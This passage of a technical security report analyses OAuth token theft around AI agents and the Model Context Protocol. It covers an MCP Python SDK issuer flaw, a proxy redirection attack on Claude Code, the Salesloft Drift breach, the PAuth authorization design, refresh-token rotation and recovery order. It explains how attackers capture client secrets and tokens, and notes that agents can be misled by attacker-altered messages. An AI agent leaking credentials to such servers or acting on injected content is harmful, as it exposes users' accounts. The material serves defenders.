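issuer="https://login.example"
```

With this setting, the SDK builds token requests only from metadata whose issuer matches exactly, and otherwise stops with an error. A client with a private key signs an assertion only after it has found the matching metadata. Without the setting, the client still uses whichever authorization server the tool server points it to. The advisory warns developers of these clients that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=".

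| Sign-in component in the SDK | Who uses it | What to do besides upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| OAuthClientProvider | Clients with a user who signs in | Clear stored client registrations once |
| ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider | Unattended clients with a secret | Pass the expected issuer |
| PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider | Unattended clients that send a signed assertion | Pass the expected issuer |
| RFC7523OAuthClientProvider | Older 1.x applications | Move to one of the two unattended components above, because this one has no issuer setting |

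The developer should fetch login.example's metadata directly from login.example and copy the issuer from it, since the comparison is exact. The official Model Context Protocol code samples for unattended clients set the issuer, so developers who start from them get the protection.

Developers with existing code can easily miss the step. Version 1.30.0 produces a deprecation warning when the issuer is absent, but Python hides these warnings by default. The release notes of 7 September listed the issuer checks under "Behaviour changes" and described the new warnings as mattering mostly to developers whose tests turn warnings into errors. That wording gave little indication that a client secret was at stake. The setting becomes compulsory only in version 3.0. Until then, a company can install the fixed version everywhere and still have exposed nightly jobs, and a scanner that checks only version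 numbers would not flag them.

Upgrading does not tie older registrations to an issuer, so the maintainers recommend clearing stored registrations. If a client may already have connected to an untrusted server, its owner should also replace the client secret. Teams on 1.x do not have to move to 2.x, since 1.x will continue to receive security patches, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK* page. For anyone who can't upgrade at all, the only protection is to connect solely to trusted tool servers.

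Strict comparison can block sign-in to genuine services, because they sometimes publish the wrong issuer. Pipada (2026), in *[Bug] OAuth metadata issuer mismatch for MCP OAuth endpoint*, reported in June that Atlassian's metadata contained a different issuer from the one its tool server advertised. The official MCP SDK for Go, which already made the comparison, refused to sign in. Model Context Protocol's proposal on issuer checks had warned that clients which start to enforce the rule may expose hidden misconfigurations. A developer whose sign-in suddenly breaks may be tempted to go back to the older version, although the error could equally be the first sign of an attack.

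### An earlier public report

Felix Billières, who blogs about security as Elliot Belt and found the name-only approval in Claude Code, had already described split endpoints publicly. In *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, he listed three things the SDK failed to check: whether the issuer matched the address where the client had looked for the metadata, whether the endpoints were on the same host as the authorization server, and whether that server had any connection to the tool server. On his blog's *Oauth* page, he says the official TypeScript SDK has the first two gaps too.

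Belt tested the idea with a client that used the SDK's own parsing functions, and his test server received the code, the verifier and the client secret. He used his own authorization page instead of a real company's, so the test demonstrated the capture but did not exchange the code at a real service, as Cycode later did.

Belt submitted the finding to Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme. Anthropic confirmed that the analysis was accurate and the attack viable, but closed the report as a duplicate of public MCP issue 1721. No patch existed when Belt published. Anthropic removed MCP's code from the programme's scope on 19 February 2026, and researchers now report such flaws through the affected project's GitHub page.

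Issue 1721 proposed that clients check the issuer returned with the authorization code. This check would not have protected a nightly job, which never receives an authorization code, although Belt thought it would close the whole class of vulnerabilities.

His other proposals also have limits. The metadata in his own test listed the test server's address as its issuer, so a check that the two matched would have accepted the metadata. Requiring every endpoint to be on the issuer's host would catch a sign-in page at login.example combined with a token endpoint elsewhere, but it would also reject legitimate services that use several hosts. Google's issuer is accounts.google.com, for example, while its token endpoint is at oauth2.googleapis.com.

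### No code on the victim's machine

An attacker can exploit the Python SDK flaw without running anything on the victim's machine. They need a tool server that the client will connect to, and they can either set one up or break into one that people already use. If the client is interactive, they also need a user to complete the sign-in. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* recommends restricting or monitoring installation scripts, because Mitiga's attack on Claude Code starts with a malicious package on the developer's computer, but this does not help against the SDK flaw.

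Most of the warning signs from the Claude Code case are missing too. Nobody has edited a settings file, and the tool server's address is the one the user chose. A list of approved tool servers blocks an unknown notes.example, but not an approved server that an attacker has taken over. A defender is more likely to notice the client connecting to an unfamiliar token endpoint, or a token request in login.example's logs that contains the correct secret but comes from an unusual network address.

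The SDK's maintainers therefore could not give Anthropic's answer to Mitiga, and they treated the flaw as a vulnerability.

Cleanup also differs. An attacker who already has the client secret can keep requesting new access tokens from login.example until someone replaces the secret, even after notes.example is disconnected.

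## Tokens stolen from an integration company (Salesloft Drift, 2025)

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot for business websites. Companies use Salesforce to keep customer and sales records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens for its customers' Salesforce, email and other accounts so that the chatbot could work with them. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

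This attacker stole data from real companies, whereas Mitiga and Cycode demonstrated their attacks as researchers. The attacker also didn't need to redirect traffic, because the tokens were already stored in one place.

### From a code repository to the token store

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They used GitHub personal access tokens, which are bearer credentials, to search for secrets. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

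CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, how they reached AWS, or why the tokens were there. According to Mandiant's final summary, the attacker also took secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. One of those secrets may have given the attacker access to AWS, but Salesloft has not confirmed this.

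Drift had to store tokens to work. Encryption alone would not have protected them from an intruder who controlled the running program, because that program must be able to decrypt them.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker then exported large volumes of support cases, account records, user details and sales opportunities. The attacker searched this data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google believes these credentials were the main goal. A password typed into a support ticket could therefore give the attacker access to a system with no connection to Drift.

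The attacker did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce itself. They deleted the query jobs they had run, but Salesforce's logs survived. Google tracks the attacker as UNC6395, a different label from ShinyHunters, the group that *Salesforce Customers Targeted in New Data Hacks Through Salesloft Drift* (Martin, 2025) links to several other attacks of that period.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins |
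| 8 August | The attacker starts exporting Salesforce data |
| 9 August | The attacker uses Drift Email tokens to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last date on which Google reports theft from Salesforce |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesloft asks customers to reconnect |
| 28 August | Google warns that all tokens connected to Drift may be compromised |
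| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, and Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion ends |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

### One store, hundreds of customers

One break-in at Drift may have exposed hundreds of customers who had not installed or clicked on anything. With Mitiga's attack or the Python SDK flaw, an attacker has to reach each victim separately.

These customers had few signs of the theft to look for, because the requests carried valid tokens and came from an application each customer had approved. The best clue was the network address. Salesloft says all Drift traffic should come from a published list of addresses, while most of the attacker's addresses that Google listed are exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

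A Salesforce customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own IP addresses would have blocked those requests. Clari, which now shares its trust page with Salesloft, recommends this kind of restriction for its own Salesforce integration. The restriction would not stop a thief who sends requests from inside the integration company's systems.

Salesloft does not say whether the attacker also had the client credentials that a web application like Drift normally needs each time it refreshes a token. The company later replaced all the client keys it managed centrally, which it says invalidated every affected OAuth token.

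### Did revocation end the access?

Salesloft and Salesforce probably cut off the attacker's access to Salesforce when they revoked the tokens, but the dates do not prove it. The last theft that Google reports took place two days earlier, so the attacker may already have finished stealing data.

Revocation should work here because the attacker had copies of tokens and, once out of Drift's systems, had no way to receive new ones. In Mitiga's attack, by contrast, the developer's replacement token passes through the attacker's proxy. Central storage also helped the defenders, because they could cancel every customer's Salesforce tokens for Drift at once.

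However, the revocation on 20 August covered only Salesforce. Salesloft told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. Google revoked those tokens and disconnected Drift from Google Workspace. Some customers had connected other services with API keys, which are fixed credentials that don't go through OAuth. Salesloft could not cancel these keys, so each customer had to revoke them with the service itself.

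Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's first notice did not tell customers that their tokens had been stolen. It asked them to sign in again that same day, but Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion continues for another 16 days. Customers who reconnected promptly may have put a new refresh token into a system that the attacker could still read.

Neither Google nor Salesloft reports that the attacker stole any of these replacements. But an intruder who still has access to a token store can collect new tokens, much as Mitiga's proxy does, so the company has to remove the intruder before its customers reconnect. Salesloft reduced this risk by taking Drift offline and replacing its credentials.

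By the end of August, Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's other products, although investigators had found no evidence of malicious activity in them. Users of those products could not synchronize records with Salesforce until the companies restored the connection.

None of these measures could recover the copied data. Larsen, who co-wrote Google's advisory, urged every organization that used the integration to look for exposed credentials and replace them, even though the stolen OAuth tokens no longer worked.

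### Stolen Claude sessions

A thief who hijacks a user's login session can also use an integration without holding its token. In August 2026 Anthropic signed some users out of Claude because malware had copied their login sessions. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains that the malware copies session cookies, which a browser presents to show that its user has already signed in. Two-factor authentication doesn't help, because it protects only the sign-in. Okta, an identity-management company, found 561 Anthropic session tokens in one collection of data from 5,871 infected computers, and 164 of the tokens had not expired when the collection appeared on Telegram on 2 August.

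According to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026), the thieves consumed their victims' Claude usage. They might have been able to do more in accounts with connected services. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes how Claude can search a user's Gmail and send messages. Someone with a stolen session might ask Claude to do this, and Google would receive an ordinary request from Claude with a valid token. Tying the token to a key would not prevent this, because Claude itself would be using the token.

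Signing the user out cuts off this route to Gmail, and the user can also revoke Claude's access in their Google account. Anthropic told victims to remove the malware first. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* reports that the malware could otherwise steal the next session the same way.

### Limiting what a token can do

The damage from the Drift theft depended on each token's permissions. With the Drift Email tokens, the attacker could read only the Google Workspace accounts specifically connected to Drift. With the Salesforce tokens, they could export records about a company's customers, staff and sales in bulk. A website chatbot probably doesn't need access to years of support cases, though it may well need to look up a sales contact.

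Narrow scopes help only if someone chooses them. Anthropic's setup instructions for one type of Google connector use read-only Drive access as an example scope, but if the administrator leaves the optional scope field empty, the connector requests a broad Google Cloud scope.

Some connectors offer no choice of scopes. When such a connector is shared, Anthropic recommends using a dedicated Google account, which has no access until someone shares particular folders and calendars with it. Anyone who captures the token can then see only what that account can see, and Google's audit log records the connector's activity under a separate identity. A company could similarly limit a Salesforce integration by restricting the user account it connects through.

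Shorter grants also limit the damage, but only partly. Google advised Salesforce customers to set session timeouts to limit how long a compromised session lasts. If all of Drift's grants had expired after seven days, a thief who began on 8 August would have lost access by 15 August at the latest. But one of the queries Google published retrieves up to 10,000 support cases at once, so a thief could take a lot of data on the first day. Customers would also have had to approve Drift again every week.

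### Permission for one task

A more ambitious approach is to authorize only the steps of a particular task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even narrow scopes give agents too much power. A scope can let an agent make bank transfers, but it does not normally specify the amount or recipient. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include these details, but someone has to know them when the user gives permission. That doesn't work for a task such as "pay a quarter of my card balance", where the agent has to look up the balance first.

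Their system, PAuth, uses the user's written request as the permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to check their Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. The user signs the text, and both banks receive it. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts the one operation that Chase should expect:

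```
condition:  Citi balance > 1000
transfer:   from the user's Chase account
            to the user's Citi card
            amount = Citi balance / 4
```

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that also covers where the number came from. The agent passes this on to Chase with its payment request. Chase checks the signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, and calculates that a quarter of $1,200 is $300. It accepts a transfer of $300 to the Citi card. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

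Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, office work, travel, and shopping, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a standard set of security tests for agents. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unnecessary tool, or skipping a condition.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Improper calls stopped |
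|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to include all details | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" means the system asked the user for permission. The results were the same whether the tools ran inside AgentDojo or as separate MCP servers. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and this cost applies once per task for each server involved.

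PAuth refuses by default any call that does not match the expected operation, which makes its perfect score on improper calls less surprising. The translation is weaker because a language model could misread the task. Two of the researchers checked the expected operations for all 100 tasks by hand and found no errors, but they acknowledge that most of their tasks were clear and self-contained.

The rewriting also shifts some of the risk to the user. In one original task, the agent had to invite a new colleague to Slack using details from a message. The rewritten version included her name, email address and channels. If an agent fills in such details from a message that an attacker has altered, the user has to spot the wrong address before signing. Sharma and colleagues assume that users review every task carefully, although they argue that people approve long streams of individual calls without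 reading them. Reviewing one request is easier than reviewing the five or more calls that 26 of the tasks required.

PAuth's experiments did not include stolen tokens, but its design should considerably limit what a thief could do with them. PAuth treats the agent as untrusted, so a thief with the agent's credentials could make only the calls that the user's task allows. The thief might still repeat a permitted payment, because PAuth relies on each server to block calls replayed from another session.

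PAuth fits an integration like Drift less well because Drift runs continuously rather than in response to individual user requests. A customer could sign a standing instruction to copy all new support cases, but a thief who copied those cases would also be acting within that instruction.

For websites that don't support PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organization run a trusted proxy that checks each call and then makes an ordinary OAuth request. They acknowledge that security would then depend on the integrity of the proxy, which would hold the OAuth tokens. An attacker who broke into the proxy could bypass PAuth's checks by stealing the tokens and using them directly, much as the attacker did with the tokens Drift stored.

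## Why refresh-token rotation does not remove an intermediary

Security teams use "rotation" to mean cancelling and replacing a credential that someone suspects has leaked. They also use it for refresh-token rotation, in which the authorization server issues a new refresh token at every refresh and cancels the old one, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. Both can defeat a thief who copied a credential once and left, but neither removes an attacker who sits between the client and a server, because the new credential travels along the same path as the old one.

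### The rules for public clients

Clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as the desktop assistant, are called public clients. RFC 9700, the security guidance the IETF published in January 2025, requires authorization servers to either tie a public client's refresh token to a key the client holds or rotate the token.

The OAuth 2.1 draft by Hardt and colleagues contains the same choice but goes further when an old refresh token is reused. A server following RFC 9700 cancels the active refresh token, while one following OAuth 2.1 also cancels the grant, the user's approval on which all the client's tokens depend.

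The July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules require authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients and recommend short-lived access tokens. The rotation rule does not mention tying the refresh token to a key, which the OAuth 2.1 passage it cites allows as an alternative to rotation.

Many companies use a third-party authorization server, and its default settings may not match MCP's rule. Duende Software (2024) changed the default in its IdentityServer product from rotating refresh tokens to reusable ones in version 7.0. An operator who kept that default and connected desktop assistants would have to turn rotation back on to comply with MCP's rule.

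### How reuse gives a thief away

Suppose the assistant signs in at 09:00 and gets a 60-minute access token and a refresh token, R1. At 10:00 it sends R1 to login.example, which returns a new access token and R2, cancels R1, and records that R1 and R2 belong to the same grant. At 11:00 the assistant exchanges R2 for R3. If nobody else has a copy, login.example receives each refresh token exactly once.

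Suppose a thief copies R1 from the assistant's storage at 09:30 and tries it at 10:20. The assistant has already used R1, so login.example refuses the request and cancels R2. The thief gets no new tokens, and the assistant can't refresh until the user signs in again.

A faster thief might use R1 at 09:40 and receive R2 with an access token that lasts until 10:40. When the assistant presents R1 at 10:00, login.example refuses it and cancels R2. The server cannot distinguish the thief from the assistant, as the IETF guidance acknowledges, so it locks both out. The thief's last access token may still work after that. If the thief refreshed again at 09:59, it would last until 10:59. While the assistant is running, a single theft therefore gives the thief at most two hours of access, with up to 60 minutes before the assistant's next refresh and up to 60 more on the last access token.

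Detection fails if the assistant never presents R1 again, perhaps because the user closed the laptop at 09:50 and went on holiday. The thief exchanges R1 for R2 and R2 for R3, and login.example receives what look like normal refreshes from one client. A thief can wait for this moment. Duende Software describes an attacker who watches the refresh tokens until they stop changing and then uses the last one.

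The attacker can also make the legitimate application stop using the stolen tokens. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, De Ryck and Waite), an IETF standard for programs that run inside a web page, points out that malicious code could delete the application's tokens after copying them. This should also work against a desktop assistant. The user would sign in again and start a new grant, and only the attacker would still be using the old one, unless the authorization server cancels it at the new sign-in.

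A fixed expiry limits this kind of theft. For browser applications, Parecki and colleagues forbid the server to extend a refresh token's preset expiry when it rotates the token. In their example, a user authorizes an application, which receives a refresh token that lasts 8 hours. When the application refreshes ten minutes later, the new refresh token lasts 7 hours and 50 minutes. After the original 8 hours, the user has to authorize the application again, and a thief's copy stops working. If the server instead resets the expiry to seven days at each use, a thief can keep access indefinitely by refreshing once a week.

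Duende's conclusion that rotation "doesn't actually provide security benefits" is too strong for an agent that runs continuously. Such an agent refreshes every hour, so if a thief has used its token, its next refresh presents the old token and reveals the theft. Duende's argument fits an assistant on an office laptop better. If the user closes the laptop at 18:00 on Friday and opens it at 09:00 on Monday, a thief has 63 hours before the assistant can present the old token.

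### False alarms and grace periods

Reuse of an old refresh token does not always mean theft. If the network loses the reply that contains R2, the assistant has only R1 and will try it again. A strict server treats this as an attack and makes the user sign in again. Duende cites these failures as another reason for changing its default.

Agents can also reuse a refresh token by accident, because several copies of one program may share a token store. MintMCP lists a Claude Code fix of 25 February 2026 for a fault in which several instances raced to refresh the token. If two instances send the refresh token R1 at the same moment, the authorization server receives the same pattern of requests as when a thief and a victim both use it.

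Some services accept an old refresh token for a short time to avoid such lockouts. A reply in *OAuth rotating tokens*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, puts Atlassian's window at 10 minutes. A developer on Shopify's forum describes a one-hour window in *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract*. A thief who presents the old token within the window can get new tokens without triggering reuse detection.

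The outcome depends on how the server treats the two replacements for R1. In *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*, Madden (2020) replied to engineers who had dealt with this problem. One of them, Vittorio Bertocci of Auth0, reasoned that every refresh token issued from R1 during the window should be equally valid. The thief and the assistant could then each keep refreshing. Jeff Craig of Google recommended that the server honour only the latest replacement. Whoever holds the earlier one would then fail at the next refresh, which at least reveals that something is wrong.

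### An intermediary causes no reuse

An attacker in front of tools.example reads only access tokens. The assistant still sends the refresh token R1 directly to login.example, which receives it once and therefore detects no reuse.

An attacker who impersonates the token endpoint and relays each refresh request sees the refresh tokens but does not need to use them separately. Each token still reaches login.example once and in the right order, so it does not trigger reuse detection. The requests may come from an unfamiliar network address, but reuse detection does not check addresses.

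Madden argued years before MCP existed that someone who can eavesdrop on the refresh request can also take the access token from the response. The weaknesses that allow eavesdropping tend to be repeatable, so the attacker can do this at every refresh. Madden thinks rotation is better suited to protecting badly stored tokens from someone with brief access, such as a passer-by who finds a device unlocked and unattended.

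Parecki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about malicious code in a web page. They distinguish code that copies the application's tokens once from code that copies them continuously, for example every ten seconds. Continuous copying counters both short token lifetimes and rotation because the attacker always has the latest tokens. The hook in Mitiga's attack gives an attacker a similar advantage outside the browser by restoring the redirection whenever Claude Code starts.

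Rotation becomes useful again once the attacker loses control of the token endpoint. Suppose a defender restores the correct address while the attacker still has a copy of R3. If the assistant and the attacker both use R3, login.example will cancel the grant on the second use.

A defender can prevent this by accident by deleting the assistant's stored tokens and asking the user to sign in again. The assistant then starts a new grant and never sends R3, so the attacker can use R3 without the assistant also trying to use it. The defender also has to revoke the old grant at the authorization server.

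### How long each kind of theft lasts

The difference between a single copy and a lasting redirection shows up clearly in a small calculation. Let L be the lifetime of an access token and D the time for which the redirection stays in place. If the attacker takes only access tokens, the longest possible access is:

```
one copied access token:     L
a redirection lasting D:     D + L
```

The extra L in the second line is there because the attacker may collect a new token just before the redirection ends.

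| Lifetime of an access token | One copied token | Redirection during an 8-hour job | Redirection for a week | Access tokens issued in that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 9 hours | 169 hours | 168 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 hours 15 minutes | 168 hours 15 minutes | 672 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 hours 5 minutes | 168 hours 5 minutes | 2,016 |

Cutting the access-token lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 reduces the exposure from a single copied token by 92%, but from a redirected eight-hour job by only about 10%, and from a week of redirection by about half a percent. It also requires twelve times as many refreshes. With rotation, the authorization server has to cancel one refresh token and store another at each refresh, and any lost reply can lock the user out.

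The table is for an agent that works without a break. If the agent instead makes its last call at 17:00 and uses one-hour tokens, an attacker who reads only access tokens loses access by 18:00 and regains it with the first call the next morning. With five-minute tokens, the attacker would lose access by 17:05. Shorter lifetimes therefore help slightly more than the table shows if the agent works only office hours, but the attacker still has access throughout the working day.

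None of these limits applies if the attacker also has a usable refresh token. An authorization server can avoid that risk by not issuing refresh tokens. The IETF guidance requires the server to base that decision on a risk assessment, and Dawson's MCP proposal addresses its advice on requesting refresh tokens to clients that can store them securely. Without a refresh token, though, an unattended night job would stop after the first hour, and the attacker would get no new tokens after that.

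### What revocation cancels

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a client cancels a token before it expires, by sending it to a revocation endpoint at the authorization server. A server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens.

A defender should revoke the refresh token or, better, the whole grant. If the client asks the server to revoke only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and a thief with a copy can use it to request another access token. A server that can revoke access tokens should cancel all those from the same grant when the client revokes the refresh token.

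Even after a revocation, an access token may continue to work, depending on how the tool server checks it. Some access tokens are references to a record at the authorization server. The tool server looks up the record each time it receives the token, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Other tokens are self-contained. They hold the user's identity, the permissions and the expiry time, and the authorization server signs them. The tool server can check the signature quickly without contacting another server, but it does not receive revocations unless the two companies have built a separate channel for them.

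Suppose an attacker captures a self-contained, one-hour access token that login.example issued at 13:59, and a defender revokes the grant at 14:00. Login.example will refuse every later refresh, but tools.example may accept the captured token until 14:59. If tokens lasted five minutes, tools.example would stop accepting it at 14:04. Shorter lifetimes do little while the redirection is still in place, but they lock the attacker out sooner after revocation.

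Defenders also have to be careful where they send the revocation request, because it contains the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that an attacker could capture valid tokens with a counterfeit revocation endpoint, and they tell clients to get the endpoint's address only from a trustworthy source. A client may have learned this address through discovery, along with that of the token endpoint. If an attacker has tampered with the discovery metadata, clicking "log out" in the assistant could send the refresh token to the attacker instead of cancelling it.

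The reply to a revocation request would not reveal a counterfeit server. A genuine server returns status code 200 whether it has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid, and the client ignores the rest of the response. A counterfeit server could return the same code without revoking the token. It is safer for the user to remove the assistant's access through the service's own account page, opened on another device.

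### The order of recovery

Recovery from a lasting redirection has to start by removing the redirection. The sequence below is for an attack like Mitiga's, with malicious code on the developer's machine.

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| Isolate the machine | New tokens can no longer reach the attacker |
| Remove whatever rewrites the configuration | Otherwise it will undo the next step |
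| Restore the server addresses from a trusted source | Otherwise the next sign-in may go through the attacker |
| Revoke the whole grant at the authorization server | This cancels refresh tokens that the attacker has already copied |
| Authorize again from a clean machine | The new tokens go only to the intended servers |

Revoking a stolen token first, as many security teams would, risks arming malware as well as giving the attacker a replacement token. On 4 August 2026 an attacker began publishing malicious versions of keyv, cacheable and other npm packages. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages and identified the malware as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials. In *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, Marinho (2026) warned that revoking the stolen token armed the malware.

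Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes an armed version in which a background program checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen token still worked. If it did not, the program would delete the developer's entire home directory. Smith, in *Keyv npm Worm Poisoned 444 Packages*, therefore advises victims to isolate the machine, remove the background program, and only then use a clean device to replace the credentials.

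During the delay, tokens that the attacker has already copied keep working. Access tokens expire within an hour, but refresh tokens last longer. A team that cannot wait could switch the machine off and revoke the grant from another device, because a watcher cannot delete files while the machine is off. The team would then have to clean the disk before anyone starts the machine normally, and it would lose any evidence in memory.

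Uninstalling the malicious npm package does not complete the second step. Akamai found in May 2026 that Mini Shai-Hulud had added itself to Claude Code's session hooks and to automated tasks in the code editor VS Code, and that both remain after the package is removed. Defenders have to look for hooks in the user's settings and in every repository on the machine.

Correcting the addresses comes next because revoking a token can prompt a new sign-in. When a tool server rejects the assistant's token with a 401, the assistant may start discovery again and open a browser window. If the configuration still contains the attacker's address, a user who approves the request gives the attacker a new grant a few minutes after the defender revoked the old one. The correct address should come from the service's documentation or the company's approved list, because a backup of the settings file may already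 contain the attacker's address.

Cleaning or rebuilding the machine does not affect token copies stored elsewhere. Florescu (2026), in *Miasma worm, Part 2*, describes a GitHub token from January that survived the complete rebuild of two computers in mid-May. Someone later used it to hijack Florescu's code repositories. Florescu had been replacing GitHub command-line tokens that month, but GitHub can hold many access tokens under one application's authorization, one for each machine and each new sign-in. Replacing the token in current use can leave the others valid, so the defender has to revoke the whole authorization.

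Partial revocation also helped the attacker who broke into Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials, but missed some that the attacker still had. On 19 March the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version labels in one Trivy repository to malicious code and published a malicious release of the scanner. According to the project's advisory, as copied in the GCVE vulnerability database, the team did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time. For a few days, the attacker could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advises companies to revoke every credential at once before issuing any replacements.

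The first three steps change when the attacker is not on the user's machine. The defender starts by disconnecting the malicious tool server in the Python SDK case, or by removing the intruder from the token store after a theft like the one at Drift.

When reauthorizing the assistant, the user should check the address in the browser and the tool-server address in the configuration before approving. The defender should also keep reading the service's audit log for at least one access-token lifetime (here, one hour) after the revocation. If tools.example accepts self-contained tokens, requests during that hour may still come from the attacker.

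## What the 2026 MCP authorization rules check

Rotation and revocation cancel existing tokens. The MCP rules of 28 July 2026 also contain checks that apply earlier, when a client is about to send a credential or a tool server is about to accept one. Each check compares two addresses and works only if the attacker has not supplied both.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the new authorization checks under "Minor changes". If an issuer comes back with an authorization code, clients must now check it. They must also store credentials separately for each issuer. The revision deprecates automatic client registration in favour of identifiers that are web addresses, although the older method will remain for at least twelve months. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) counts six changes to authorization and notes that all the underlying ideas have been familiar in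 OAuth for years. The checks on the tool server's address date from the June 2025 revision.

| Check | Who makes it | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Resource metadata (RFC 9728) | Client | The address in the tool server's metadata and the address the client contacted |
| Audience (RFC 8707) | Authorization server, then tool server | The server the token is for and the servers they recognise |
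| Issuer match (RFC 8414) | Client | The issuer in the authorization server's metadata and the issuer whose metadata the client requested |
| Returned issuer (RFC 9207) | Client | The issuer sent back with the authorization code and the one the client recorded before sign-in |
| Separate credentials | Client | The issuer that supplied a stored credential and the one about to receive it |

### Which tool server a token is for

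When the assistant asks login.example for a token, it must name the tool server the token is for in the `resource` field. The Model Context Protocol requires this field in both the authorization request and the token request, whether or not the authorization server supports it. For the issue tracker, the value is https://tools.example. The authorization server, login.example, should include that address in the token's audience, and tools.example must reject any token whose audience does not include it.

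A token's audience limits where a thief can use it. A malicious operator of notes.example receives every token the assistant sends there, but tools.example will refuse those tokens. The audience doesn't stop someone who captures a token on its way to tools.example from using it there.

The client checks the resource metadata before it asks for a token. This check prevents a malicious server from sending clients to metadata that impersonates a different server (McGuinness and Parecki, 2026, *Update to OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata Resource Identifier Validation*).

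They also consider the rule too strict, because a service with a separate address for each user's record would need a separate metadata file for each one. They propose accepting metadata from the same host and port if its path matches the first segments of the requested path. Metadata for `/api/v1` would then cover `/api/v1/accounts` but not `/api/v10`. The host would still have to match, so the relaxed rule would not help an attacker on another host. That version of their draft expired on 28 August 2026.

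### When the client starts from a local address

In Mitiga's attack, the server address stored in the client is false. For example, malicious code might replace https://tools.example in the assistant's settings with the address of a local proxy. The assistant has no record of the old address, so it treats the proxy as the tool server and uses the proxy's address in every comparison.

The resource metadata check therefore stops the attack only if the proxy doesn't change the metadata. If the proxy inserts its own address there, the assistant asks login.example for a token for that address. If the proxy hasn't changed the sign-in address, that request goes directly from the user's browser to login.example, so the proxy cannot correct the `resource` field.

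Login.example should refuse, because it has no tool server registered at a local address. If it ignores the field, it may issue a token for its usual audience, tools.example. The assistant sends this token to the proxy, which keeps a copy and forwards the request. Tools.example finds its own address in the token's audience and returns the tickets.

| What the proxy does with the metadata | What login.example does with the `resource` field | Result |
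|---|---|---|
| Passes it on unaltered | The assistant never sends the request | The assistant stops, if it makes the comparison |
| Replaces the address with its own | Refuses the unknown address | The proxy gets no token |
| Replaces the address with its own | Ignores it | The proxy gets a token that works at tools.example |

The standard also defines a resource identifier as an HTTPS address, so a strict client could refuse a proxy that uses plain HTTP. But developers often test tool servers at local HTTP addresses, and a client that exempts those addresses from the HTTPS rule would exempt the proxy too.

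Model Context Protocol requires clients to send a tool server only tokens issued by that server's authorization server. This rule may not protect a client that already has a token for tools.example. The proxy can accurately copy the authorization server's name, login.example, from the original metadata, and login.example did issue the stored token. A client that files its tokens only by issuer could therefore send the old token to the proxy without a new sign-in and still follow this particular rule.

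McGuinness and Parecki suggest that clients store tokens by both issuer and resource. The assistant would then find no token under the local address and would have to request one from login.example, which could refuse. Claude Code stores sign-ins separately for each endpoint, which should have the same effect.

### Authorization servers that ignore the resource field

Model Context Protocol states that the `resource` field ties a token to one tool server only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Many companies use an authorization server they bought years before MCP existed, and it may not read the field even though clients must send it.

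A client may ask for a token for one address and receive one with a broader audience. It usually can't tell, because, as McGuinness and Parecki point out, it has no standard way to check. A proposal by McGuinness and Hanson would have the authorization server identify the resource when it returns the token.

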